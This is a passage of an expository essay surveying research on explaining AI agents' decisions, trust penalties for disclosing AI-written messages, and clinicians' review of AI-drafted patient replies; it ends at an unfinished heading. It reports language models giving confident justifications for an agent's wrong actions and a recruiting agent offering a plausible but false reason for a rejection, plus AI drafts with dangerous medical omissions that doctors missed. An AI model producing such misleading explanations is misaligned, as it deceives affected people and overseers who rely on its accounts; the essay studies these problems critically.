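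A model that explains another agent's decisions can also justify wrong ones. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) reports that three older models justified 80–95% of the wrong actions of an agent managing electricity generation, though the prompt presupposed that each action had a good reason. A company's request to "explain to this applicant why we rejected her" presupposes the same thing. Given the packet above, a model could easily write that she had not shown the required experience. It would be safer to ask first whether the evidence supports the decision.

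Montese, Alvarez-Napagao and Gimenez-Abalos argue that researchers who study how agents explain themselves rely on language models so widely that they are "polluting the definition of explanation and explainability". They also argue that putting a language model into an agent affects how reliable its explanations are, and that some design choices limit the questions the agent can reliably answer.

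Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, argues that an explanation should answer a why-question by selecting the causes of the behaviour. It is also part of a conversation, so it should be concise, relevant, reliable and understandable. People usually explain actions by their purpose, so an explanation of an agent's behaviour should do the same. Montese doubts that language models can give these causes, because they learn to predict the next piece of text, not what language means.

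That argument from training seems hasty. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations help observers predict the models' decisions, which would be odd if the explanations were unconnected to the causes of those decisions. The complaint about the definition is harder to dismiss. The agent's reply to the payroll applicant was concise, relevant and understandable, and anyone judging it as conversation would have called it a good explanation.

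Montese's own method avoids relying on the agent's words. It builds a graph from many observations of what an agent does in each situation:

P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

The left side is the probability that the agent, in state s, takes action a and reaches state s′. To test whether the agent has a purpose, such as letting a pedestrian cross, the researcher adds up the probabilities of all the paths from the current state that fulfil it. A high total suggests that the agent intends to fulfil it. Montese and others have used such graphs on data from real driving scenes to answer questions such as why an autonomous car stopped.

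A graph of many recruiting runs might show that the agent almost never shortlists someone with a blank field, whatever it writes about them. But a researcher has to list the possible states and purposes first, which is much easier for traffic than for free-form CVs and emails. The total also mixes how strongly an agent pursues a purpose with how easy that purpose is to achieve, a flaw that Montese is trying to correct.

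Even when a list of causes is correct, someone has to choose which ones to mention. Mahon, Ford and Hackett argue in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs* that a good explanation depends partly on what the listener already believes. The recruiter, who believes that the applicant has no payroll experience, needs to hear about her CV, while the applicant, who knows what her CV says, needs to hear that the system's record of it was blank.

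### Turning an agent's text into arguments

People judge each other's reasoning by arguments they can check, because they can't observe what happens in each other's brains. *The Argument is the Explanation* (Cakar and Kristensson, 2026) proposes judging agents' reasoning the same way. Its method, structured argumentation, breaks an agent's text into separate claims and identifies which claims support or attack each other.

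One language model extracts the claims, and a smaller model labels each pair of claims as support, attack or no relation. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of claims, so the system can compare only claims from nearby sections. The user can also supply a list of facts, which can attack claims but cannot be attacked by them.

The system then looks for admissible sets of claims. A set is admissible if none of its claims attack each other and at least one of them attacks each outside claim that attacks the set. Nothing can attack a fact, so no admissible set contains a claim that conflicts with one.

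Suppose the recruiting agent wrote that it should reject the applicant because she had little payroll experience and lacked the German that the job required. If the facts include the six years on her CV and the recruiter's note that German would be useful, they contradict both reasons, and nothing is left to support the rejection. But if someone drew up the facts from the extracted fields, they would not contradict the false claim about her experience.

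Cakar and Kristensson measured both stages with F1, a score that falls when a model misses correct items or adds wrong ones. Claim extraction scored 94.4 out of 100 on student essays, or 87.0 when the boundaries of each claim had to match exactly. Labelling the relations in short argumentative texts was harder. GPT-4.1 scored 81, and the smaller model, which the system uses, scored about 79. The smaller model found only about 70% of the attacks, and each missed attack could leave a false claim unchallenged.

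The researchers demonstrated the system on a risk assessment written by a team of agents. The agents had instructions to object when they disagreed, but support links still outnumbered attacks by 12 to 1. In a 2008 debate between Barack Obama and John McCain, the ratio was 4 to 1. A text in which agents mostly build on each other's points can be consistent and wrong throughout, so finding errors depends mostly on checking its statements against facts. The researchers planted facts that contradicted particular statements, and the system identified those attacks. It is not yet known how many ordinary errors it would catch, or whether people would make better decisions with it.

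The method checks whether an argument is sound, but not whether it produced the decision. Cakar and Kristensson intend this, and it is reasonable for someone contesting a rejection. If every stated reason fails, the company should reconsider, whatever happened inside the model. The method works less well when the stated reasons are sound but an unstated one, such as a bias against older applicants, produced the decision.

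### Private data and unread records

All these methods work better with fuller records, but fuller records also expose more about people. The agent ranked the payroll applicant against 179 others, so a complete account of her rejection would include facts from their CVs. Raza and colleagues recommend selective disclosure, particularly for an agent's memory and what passes through its tools. The applicant could see her own extracted fields, the criteria and her rank, while an auditor under a duty of confidentiality could see the rest.

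A company can give out a document's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and later prove that it hasn't changed the document, without showing it to anyone in the meantime. But hashes hide short entries poorly. Anyone can compute the hashes of "German: yes" and "German: no" and see which one matches, unless the company adds a secret random string before hashing. And once the company deletes the applicant's CV, nobody can compare the extracted fields with it, even though its hash remains.

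People are also less likely to read fuller records. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that a complete history can overwhelm people, and many of the Magentic-UI users missed errors even when they had only one run to check. A recruiter will not read 170 packets, so it makes more sense to have software search them for specific warning signs, such as a rejection in which a missing value counted against the applicant, and send only the flagged packets to a person. Somebody has to think of each warning sign first, and that may happen only after a complaint.

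### When several agents take part

Suppose three agents from different suppliers share the work. One extracts facts from CVs, another ranks the applicants and a third writes the emails. Each could produce a respectable packet. The packets would show that the extraction agent passed on the fields it found, the ranking agent applied the criteria to the fields it received, and the email agent wrote to the people on its list.

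Raza and colleagues propose linking such packets in a provenance graph, which connects files, actions, tools and agents to show where each part came from and who was responsible for it. An investigator could start from the applicant's email and work back through the ranking and the blank field to her CV. The graph should also include the messages that agents exchange, and let investigators attribute a result to a tool, an agent or the whole team. Some results can be attributed only to the team, for example when several agents settle on a conclusion that none of them reached alone. In their survey of interpretability methods, multi-agent systems are among the areas with the largest gaps.

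A complete graph would show where the dates disappeared, but people could still disagree about who was responsible. The extraction supplier could point out that it never claimed the applicant had no experience. The ranking supplier could reply that it could not have known the CV contained dates. The company chose to connect the two tools, and may not have known that a blank meant "not found" in one and "none" in the other. The company could settle much of this disagreement in advance by requiring every supplier to mark missing values as "unknown", as Zhao and Wei advise, and to record which tool failed to find them.

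## What happens to trust when people learn that AI wrote the message?

The payroll applicant will probably never see the records behind her rejection, but she may well find out that AI wrote the email. She might notice a label, recognise the style or hear it from someone at the company. Knowing this could change her opinion of the recruiter even if nobody discovers the lost dates. Researchers usually measure such changes by showing people the same message or piece of work with and without a statement that AI helped produce it.

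### Thirteen experiments on disclosure

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments that provide much of the evidence about trust at work. More than 5,000 people took part (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). They judged professors, supervisors, subordinates, analysts, designers and investment funds on tasks that included writing, data analysis and art. In every experiment, people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. Students' trust fell by 16% when a professor used AI for grading, investors' trust in firms fell by 18% when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%.

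Glessmer (2025) points out that students had less trust in a professor who disclosed using AI to grade than in one who left the grading to a teaching assistant, so handing work to someone else doesn't explain the loss of trust.

Schilke and Reimann also looked for conditions that would remove the effect. Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI was used only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and whether or not people already knew that AI was involved. Algorithm aversion, the general reluctance to rely on a computer's judgement, did not fully explain the effect. The drop in trust was smaller among people who liked new technology or thought AI was accurate, but they still trusted the discloser less.

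Trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running an AI detector, than when the person admitted it.

### Why using AI can seem improper

Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust through legitimacy, the perception that someone's conduct is proper in a given setting. People expect a person to do certain work, and a disclosure draws their attention to the fact that a person didn't do it. That would explain why even people who already knew about the AI reacted to the disclosure.

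A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026), divided legitimacy into three parts. Typicality is whether people normally do the job this way. Commitment is whether the person seems to put in effort and take responsibility. Authenticity is whether the result is sincere and reflects the person's own judgement.

Their first study used a case close to the payroll applicant's. They asked 130 people to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources had started using ChatGPT to screen applicants and draw up shortlists. Seventy-six had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate. One objected that the manager was not looking at all the candidates herself, and another that she might not see the real person behind an application. The answers fitted the three parts well, but the questions had steered people towards them. For example, someone who has just read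 a definition that mentions common practice is likely to reply that AI screening isn't common practice.

In the second study, 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed one of their coworkers. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the other half saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a moderate difference. The ratings suggest that disclosure made the director's conduct seem less typical, which made the director seem less committed and less authentic. Those impressions may then have lowered trust. The researchers measured these perceptions but did not vary them separately, so the order of the steps is uncertain.

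People who saw the loading symbol presumably assumed that the director had written the letter. The difference in trust therefore reflects both the discovery that AI wrote it and the director's openness about that. A company that wants to know whether honesty helps needs to separate these two effects, and the comparison with exposure comes closest to doing so in these experiments.

### Why praise suffers more than a meeting reminder

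Cardon and Coman (2025) examined an everyday email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. According to *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere, caring* (Dolan, 2025), 1,158 US professionals each read one of eight scenarios. The sender was either the participant or the participant's supervisor, and AI help ranged from light editing to writing most of the email from a short prompt. The researchers marked the passages that AI had written or edited.

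When AI help was low, 93% of participants agreed that the supervisor was the author of the email, compared with 25% when help was high and the prompt wasn't visible. According to HR Dive, more than 80% considered supervisors sincere when help was low, but only 40% to 52% did when it was high. Participants still found the heavily assisted emails at least as effective as the lightly assisted ones, and most were comfortable with a supervisor using AI this way.

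Participants judged their own use of AI more gently than a manager's. In USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*, Cardon attributes this to people assuming that they would read through their own AI-written email and make it sound like themselves, but that a manager would not bother. If so, someone who lets an agent write to colleagues will tend to underestimate how badly those colleagues may take it.

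A congratulatory message matters partly because someone took the trouble to write it. Zhu and Molnar (2025) relate this in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* to signalling theory, which holds that a signal is more credible when it takes effort or resources to send and is hard to fake. A handwritten apology shows more remorse than a text message because it takes more effort. When AI can produce a warm and thoughtful apology in seconds, the text is weaker evidence that the sender is sorry.

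*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) tests this idea with messages that apologise or blame. Participants rated how likely each message was to come from a warm sender and from a cold one. They learned less about the sender's moral character from messages with an AI label. A label would remove little of this information from a meeting reminder, because the recipient mainly needs the right time and room.

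Employees in Cardon and Coman's study made a similar distinction, accepting AI for reminders and other routine information but wanting little of it in praise, motivation or personal feedback. These are opinions that the experiment didn't test, since everyone in it read a congratulatory email and nobody rated a reminder. The dismissal letter also shows that a sender can lose trust even when the message isn't warm. A rejection email probably falls between routine and personal messages, because it is routine for the company that sends 170 of them but personal for each applicant.

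### How much should a disclosure say?

Admitting to light AI help seems to reduce trust less than admitting to heavy help, but it probably still reduces it somewhat. Cardon says that light editing brings almost no penalty, whereas Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when AI had only proofread. These findings can be reconciled. Cardon and Coman's scenarios all involved at least some AI help, so they couldn't measure a small loss against an email written without AI. Zhu and Molnar cite a 2023 study by Glikson and Asscher in which people found AI-assisted apologies less sincere and were less willing to forgive. These effects were smaller when AI had only translated the text or corrected its grammar.

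Longer disclosures can backfire. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people read short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. They first read articles with no disclosure, then articles with either a one-line disclosure, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool", or a detailed one. The detailed disclosure listed what AI had done, such as drafting and factual synthesis, said that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

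Trust scores and willingness to subscribe fell only with the detailed disclosures. People also checked the articles' sources more often after reading a disclosure, especially a detailed one. About two-thirds still preferred the detailed version, and most of those who preferred the one-line version wanted to be able to open the details when they needed them.

The detailed disclosures changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which part lowered trust. Describing AI's role in gathering facts may have worried readers more than the human review reassured them. The articles without disclosures also always came first, so comparisons with them are less reliable than the comparison between short and long disclosures.

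Prajod and colleagues treat source-checking as a sign of lower trust, although participants said they checked mainly because the topic interested them. When an agent sends someone a message, disclosure should perhaps encourage the recipient to check more. A short label with details one click away would suit most of these readers, but the researchers did not test that format.

### Does the penalty fade as AI becomes normal?

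If people distrust AI use because it seems unusual, they should mind it less as it becomes common. Schilke and Reimann expect this could happen, because people who see nothing odd in AI use may never ask whether it was lazy or insincere.

The best evidence that this loss of trust fades comes from programmers. For *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review the same four pieces of code. For each reviewer, they randomly varied whether the code's author was junior or senior and whether the author had used AI. Of the reviewers, 97.8% used AI to write code themselves.

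The AI disclosure had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author. The estimated effect on perceived competence was −0.034 on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval −0.130 to +0.061). Reviewers did rate identical code lower when its author was junior, so they weren't ignoring author information altogether.

Butler and colleagues summarise an earlier study with a similar result, which Gai and colleagues ran at a large Chinese technology company. Reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, and almost all of that drop came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves.

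Some of the Microsoft engineers may have missed the disclosure, which was in a short note above the code, and Butler and colleagues did not ask whether they had seen it. At least some noticed, since reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written comments on code with the disclosure and 7 of 236 on code without it. The study also took place in late 2025 and measured views of competence and laziness. Reviewers can run code to see whether it works, but there is no similar test for a congratulatory message.

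A survey at the same company shows that the resentment persists even where using AI is normal. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft employees what they considered good and bad practice when a coworker sent them AI-supported work. Of the roughly 990 whose answers they analysed, 63.6% said the sender should read and verify the work first. Another 15.0% described searching such work for signs that a person had reviewed it, and losing trust in the sender if they found none. And 5.9% objected to automating personal communication or using AI against coworkers, for instance to rank them. One wrote that an AI-written message shows "I'm not important enough for this person to actually write an email themselves."

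Only 5.0% rejected special disclosure, some because they thought AI use was too ordinary to mention, but only 11.9% asked for a statement that AI was involved. The question was open-ended, so the figures show what came to mind, not how many would agree if asked. Still, these employees seem to care more about whether a colleague read the result than whether the colleague used AI.

*The authenticity penalty* (2026) summarises 16 experiments on creative writing with more than 27,000 people, who also valued the writing less if they believed AI was involved. The effect persisted from March 2023 to June 2024, well before AI use reached its present level.

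Some studies found no penalty even early on. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports no change in how people perceived a message's tone when they believed AI had helped write it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and Yang in which an AI label did not significantly affect how accurate or credible people found online content. Both results concern the text rather than its sender, a distinction Cardon and Coman's participants also made. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports both positive and negative effects in advertising. It also notes that the main disclosure experiments it reviews used US, Dutch and UK samples, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

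So the trust penalty probably fades first where people use AI themselves and can check the work. There is much less reason to expect it to fade for apologies and praise.

### Honest senders pay, silent ones usually don't

Zhu and Molnar measured what a sender gains by not saying whether AI wrote a message. In November 2024 they showed 647 people an email from "Alex": a thank-you note, an application for a job as a nanny or data analyst, or feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all the emails, but the participants received different information about them. They then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and trustworthiness. In the table, zero is the average across all participants.

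| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex may or may not have used AI | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it all and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

People who were told nothing about AI judged Alex as favourably as those who believed that Alex had written every word, so Alex kept full credit for an AI-written message by not disclosing it. The disclosure tested here was about as damaging as possible because it said that Alex hadn't changed a word. Admitting to less AI use would presumably have done less damage.

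A reminder that Alex might have used AI lowered the ratings only a little. Zhu and Molnar used the averages to estimate how likely those participants thought it was. If an uncertain reader's impression is a weighted mix of the other two, then

p = (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.19

So these readers acted as if there were roughly a one-in-five chance that AI had written the email. Zhu and Molnar consider this naive, because 46% of the participants had used AI for a message in the previous two weeks. That comparison is weak, because many of them had done so on only a few days, and the share of messages written entirely by AI could easily have been below one in five. The ratings given without any mention of AI are stronger evidence of naivety, because those readers did not lower their ratings at all for the chance that AI had written the email.

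Some senders may not disclose that they used AI because they think readers can tell. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research by Hwang and others in which workers assumed that clients could recognise AI use and so did not actively disclose it, though the clients wanted to know. Long found in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that audiences did not suspect AI in well-made public health messages, but that a later revelation substantially damaged the source's trustworthiness.

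A little algebra shows when silence pays. Let S be the trust a sender enjoys if nobody finds out, D the trust after disclosing and E the trust after exposure, with S > D > E. If the chance of exposure is q, the average result of saying nothing is (1 − q)S + qE. This is better than disclosing as long as

q < (S − D) / (S − E)

Suppose trust in a sender starts at 100 points and falls by 18 if the sender discloses using AI, or by 30 if the sender says nothing and is found out. The 18 is in line with the experiments, but the 30 is invented. With these numbers, saying nothing preserves more trust on average unless the chance of being found out is above 60%, which is high for a single email.

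A company whose agent writes its messages has more reason to disclose this than a person who occasionally asks AI for help, because the agent sends so many messages that someone is more likely to find out. If each of the 170 rejected applicants independently had a 2% chance of discovering that AI wrote the email, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.98¹⁷⁰, or about 97%. One disappointed applicant may do little harm unless they post the discovery online, where the other 169 could see it.

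### Common rules, human review and messages people write themselves

A rule requiring everyone to disclose AI use would remove the advantage of staying silent, if everyone obeyed it. People who disclose could still lose trust, since *The transparency dilemma* reports a loss of trust even when disclosure is mandatory. Schilke and Reimann warn that a mandate without strong enforcement would penalise the people who comply. They suggest combining any mandate with a campaign that presents AI use as a normal part of the job.

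*The Fabricated Front* (2026) is more doubtful about rules. Drawing on 1,250 interviews with professionals, it argues that if policies ignore what different audiences can inspect, people will make the required disclosures but the concealment will continue. For example, a recruiter could add "written with AI assistance" to every email without telling applicants that nobody had read their files.

Common disclosure rules might still have an advantage over individual disclosures, because reliable labels would lift suspicion from people who write their own messages. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes the "Replicant Effect", in which people penalise AI-written text when they believe it is mixed in with human writing and can't be sure which is which. None of these studies tested a workplace in which everyone discloses.

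In Schilke and Reimann's experiments and in the news study, mentioning a human reviewer did not prevent the loss of trust. The reviewers were unnamed, however, and a named person who says what they checked might be more convincing. Choudhuri and colleagues propose that AI-supported work come with a short summary of who is accountable, what AI contributed, who checked which parts and what remains unresolved. They have not tested whether the summary increases recipients' trust.

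A few of the Microsoft employees, 14 in all, also said that a note asking the reader to verify AI-generated content doesn't count as disclosure, because it hands the reader the work that the sender skipped. A false claim of review would be worse. If the email to the payroll applicant had ended with "reviewed by our recruitment team", the only review behind that claim would have been a single click on a summary that didn't mention her.

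Having people write some messages themselves has the most support, because it avoids the penalty where it seems to be largest. A manager can let an agent send meeting reminders and still write the apologies and the praise. This takes time, so an organisation has to choose which messages people will write. The company in the payroll case could hardly write 170 personal rejections, but a recruiter could write to the few applicants who were interviewed and answer anyone who asks for reasons.

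### When an agent writes alone

In nearly all these experiments, a person gets help from AI with a text and then chooses to send it, whereas an agent may write and send a message that its user has never seen. Glessmer quotes Schilke and Reimann's finding that people trusted a person who disclosed AI help even less than an autonomous AI agent that did the same task. Their explanation is that shared work leaves it unclear who did what. An email from an agent's own address might therefore raise fewer doubts than one that a recruiter signs but AI mostly wrote.

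But this compares trust in a person with trust in a machine. It doesn't show what people think of a sender who has a machine write the message, which a recruiter or employer would need to know. If readers mind most that the sender paid them no attention, a message the sender never read should do more harm than one the sender only had help writing.

The scenarios in these studies are also mostly invented, and they usually ask people to judge a stranger from a single piece of work. Someone who has worked with the sender for ten years might be more forgiving of an AI-written apology, or more hurt by it. Participants also have nothing at stake, unlike an applicant who hoped to get the job.

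Disclosure should sometimes lower trust, though most of this research treats lower trust as a drawback. Suppose the email to the payroll applicant had said that an AI system had assessed her application, that a recruiter had approved the shortlist, and that no person had read her CV. She would probably have thought less of the company, but she would also have had a good reason to ask for someone to read her CV.

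## What happens when AI drafts a clinician's messages to patients?

A doctor's reply to a patient can be routine or personal, and a mistake in it can cause physical harm. AI drafts of these replies are the best-studied sensitive use of AI-written messages, because researchers have studied them in working clinics as well as in experiments.

Nearly 90% of US health systems have a patient portal, a secure website or app where patients can see test results and write to their clinicians. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the pandemic increased message volume by 157%, and volume has stayed high since. Clinicians often answer these messages outside working hours.

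When a patient's message arrives, the record system sends it to a language model, sometimes with parts of the patient's record, and the model drafts a reply. The clinician chooses "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply", edits or writes the reply, and sends it. More than 100 health systems use AI to help with clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

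A drafting tool is simpler than the recruiting agent because it takes one step and a clinician approves every message. IMDA recommends such approval before an irreversible action, so these tools are a good test of how well such approval works.

### The Duke survey

In late 2023, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues surveyed volunteers on a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina for *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025). Of 2,511 members, 1,455 responded. Over three weeks, they each received three invented exchanges: a request for a repeat prescription, a question about a side effect, and a question about a possible cancer on a scan.

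Doctors wrote some of the replies and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which doctors checked and changed very little. Some replies came with a statement naming a human or an AI as the author, and others had no statement. The researchers assigned these statements at random, so some were false. This let them separate people's reactions to the text from their reactions to its supposed author.

People preferred the AI's text. On a five-point scale, it scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.37), 0.28 higher for usefulness and 0.43 higher for how cared for people felt. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed, which may explain much of the difference.

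Naming AI as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with naming a human (0.05 to 0.22), and by 0.09 points compared with no statement (0.01 to 0.17). When the statement named AI, 78% of people were satisfied, compared with 81% when there was no statement and 82% when it named a human. Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the statement's effect depended on who had actually written the text. Subtraction therefore suggests that an AI reply labelled as AI would still score about 0.2 points above a doctor's reply with no label.

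That penalty is much smaller than the losses of trust in the workplace experiments, but the two aren't directly comparable. The Duke participants rated their satisfaction with an exchange, and someone can be satisfied with a helpful reply while thinking a little less of the doctor who sent it. The participants also weren't waiting to hear about their own scans. None of the 23 studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed involved patients who had received AI-drafted replies during a pilot.

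The drop did not differ significantly between the prescription, the side effect and the possible cancer, although Cavalier and colleagues had expected people to mind AI more when the topic was serious. The sample may have been too small to detect a difference. Hu and colleagues describe a survey by Nov and others in which 392 people trusted chatbots less as the task became more complex. That survey asked about advice from a chatbot, whereas the Duke replies came in an exchange with a clinician, and people may worry less about AI if they assume a doctor has read the message.

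The effect of different wordings is unknown. In a follow-up, 893 participants ranked five possible disclosures, and a third put the shortest one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Duke was adopting it when the study came out, but nobody had measured how satisfied participants were with a message that carried it. People may have liked it partly because it still names Dr. T. as the writer, which would be hard to defend if Dr. T. had sent the AI's draft unchanged.

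### How clinicians use the drafts

Seven of the studies in the review by Hu and colleagues took place in live record systems, all using GPT-4 inside products from Epic, a large supplier of health-record software. Clinicians used 12% of the drafts in one pilot and 20% in another. In a third, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, but nurses had joined by then, so it isn't clear that doctors were using more drafts. Only 2.6% of the drafts in that pilot went out with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 366 studies, 35 of them on AI-drafted replies, and also found low use of the drafts and a near-universal need for edits.

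The evidence on how AI drafts affect clinicians' time is mixed. In one of the pilots, reading, writing and reply times did not change, but clinicians reported a lighter task load and less exhaustion. In another, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long to reply as before and sent longer messages.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York for ten months and found that they used 19.4% of the AI's drafts. Replies that began with a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for replies written from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Part of that small difference may be because clinicians chose drafts for the easier messages. The system also produced drafts for every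 message, including the 80% that got no reply, so staff had more to look at.

Newer work hasn't settled whether AI drafts save clinicians time. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) describes a study in which adopting a drafting tool was linked to longer turnaround times, although AI-drafted replies themselves were linked to faster ones. After-hours work did not fall. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) reports on a study by Poursoltan and others in which edits to clinical interpretation took the most time per message, while scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so frequent.

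In an experiment at an Indian eye hospital, nearly all of the time that AI drafts saved came from drafts the surgeons left unchanged. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine surgeons answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some starting from a GPT-4o draft. Answers from scratch took 52 seconds on average, and answers that began with a draft took 28. But the surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 drafts, and those took 50 seconds each.

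### Warmer, longer and short of questions

Every study in the review by Hu and colleagues that compared lengths found AI replies considerably longer than human ones. In a set of 50 replies to upset or angry patients, the AI's were about three times as long, and the researchers thought some could inflame the conversation. Empathy was more often a strength of the AI replies, and clinicians tend to keep that part of the draft. In one pilot, doctors kept the pleasantries and rewrote the substance, so a patient may be getting medical advice from the doctor and sympathy from the model. Workplace studies suggest that people mind AI most in personal messages, so this could be awkward if patients learned of it.

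The drafts also differ from clinicians' replies in medical content. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) draws on 146,000 real exchanges from a US hospital and compares clinicians' replies with drafts from three small language models that had received no special training or instructions for the task.

| Share of replies containing | Clinicians | Models |
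|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

A clinician would often ask how long the pain has lasted, but these models explained what it probably was and what to do about it. Instructions that listed the themes of a good reply raised the share of drafts with questions about symptoms to 26%, but the models still gave far more assessments and plans than clinicians did.

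Seegmiller and colleagues also estimated how much editing a draft would save. Let P be the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and R the share of the clinician's intended reply that the draft already covers. They combine the two as

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

On a set of partly synthetic messages, drafts from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about themes, covered 43% of what the clinician wanted to say (recall 0.43), but the clinician would have deleted 80% of the drafted content (precision 0.20). The average score was 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as about a quarter less editing. Another clinician's reply, used as a draft, scored 0.24. Much of the editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians, so a better general-purpose model may not remove it.

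Hospitals can probably improve on the standard drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages and preferred those from two hospital-managed models over Epic's drafts. The gap was largest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness. Some clinical recommendations still caused concern, and the study concludes that a person must review replies before they are sent.

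### Drafts with planted errors

Biro and colleagues tested that safeguard in 2025. They asked 20 primary-care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies in a simulated inbox, edit them as needed and send them. Four drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics, one misspelled the name of a medicine and one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. Another missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

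PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the errors in four faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Only five noticed the problem with the child. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. The others who missed an error had edited the draft but left the error in, so edits don't show that a doctor caught the error.

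The patients were fictitious, so no one was harmed. Doctors might do better with patients they know, or worse at the end of a long day. The results also don't show how many of these doctors would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had read the child's message without a draft. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

### How much does a clinician's review protect patients?

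Suppose clinicians start from a draft for 10,000 replies and 1% of the drafts, a rate invented for illustration, contain a serious error. If clinicians miss two-thirds of errors, as in the simulation, about 67 of the 100 faulty replies will reach patients. One study in the review by Hu and colleagues used hypothetical cancer patients and found that about 7% of unedited drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Better models will presumably make fewer errors, but Biro and colleagues suggest that doctors may have become less watchful because most of the drafts were correct.

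Omissions are especially hard to catch by proofreading. A draft about stomach viruses can seem sensible until the doctor rereads the patient's message and notices the symptoms of diabetes. To catch the omission, a reviewer has to work out what the reply should contain, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

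A draft that isn't plainly wrong can also change the advice a patient gets. One surgeon in the study by Sharma and colleagues would tell patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left "one week" in the draft because it was "not completely wrong". Another worried that the drafts were changing how doctors think.

Drafts can help a busy doctor avoid sending a careless reply, although they can also lead the doctor to miss a dangerous one. Other surgeons rated the replies without knowing how their colleagues had produced them, and judged those based on drafts more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. They flagged 14 answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with seven edited drafts. The answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters, and those that began with a draft averaged 335.

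The statement "A clinician reviewed it" gives a patient little reassurance, because it is true both of a doctor who opened the record and rewrote the advice and of one who glanced at a friendly paragraph and pressed send. Record systems could log whether the clinician opened the patient's test results before replying, and hospitals could plant test errors in a training inbox to measure how many their staff catch. A hospital would learn more from either measure than from a count of approved messages, though neither would prove that a particular reply was safe.

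### Should patients be told?

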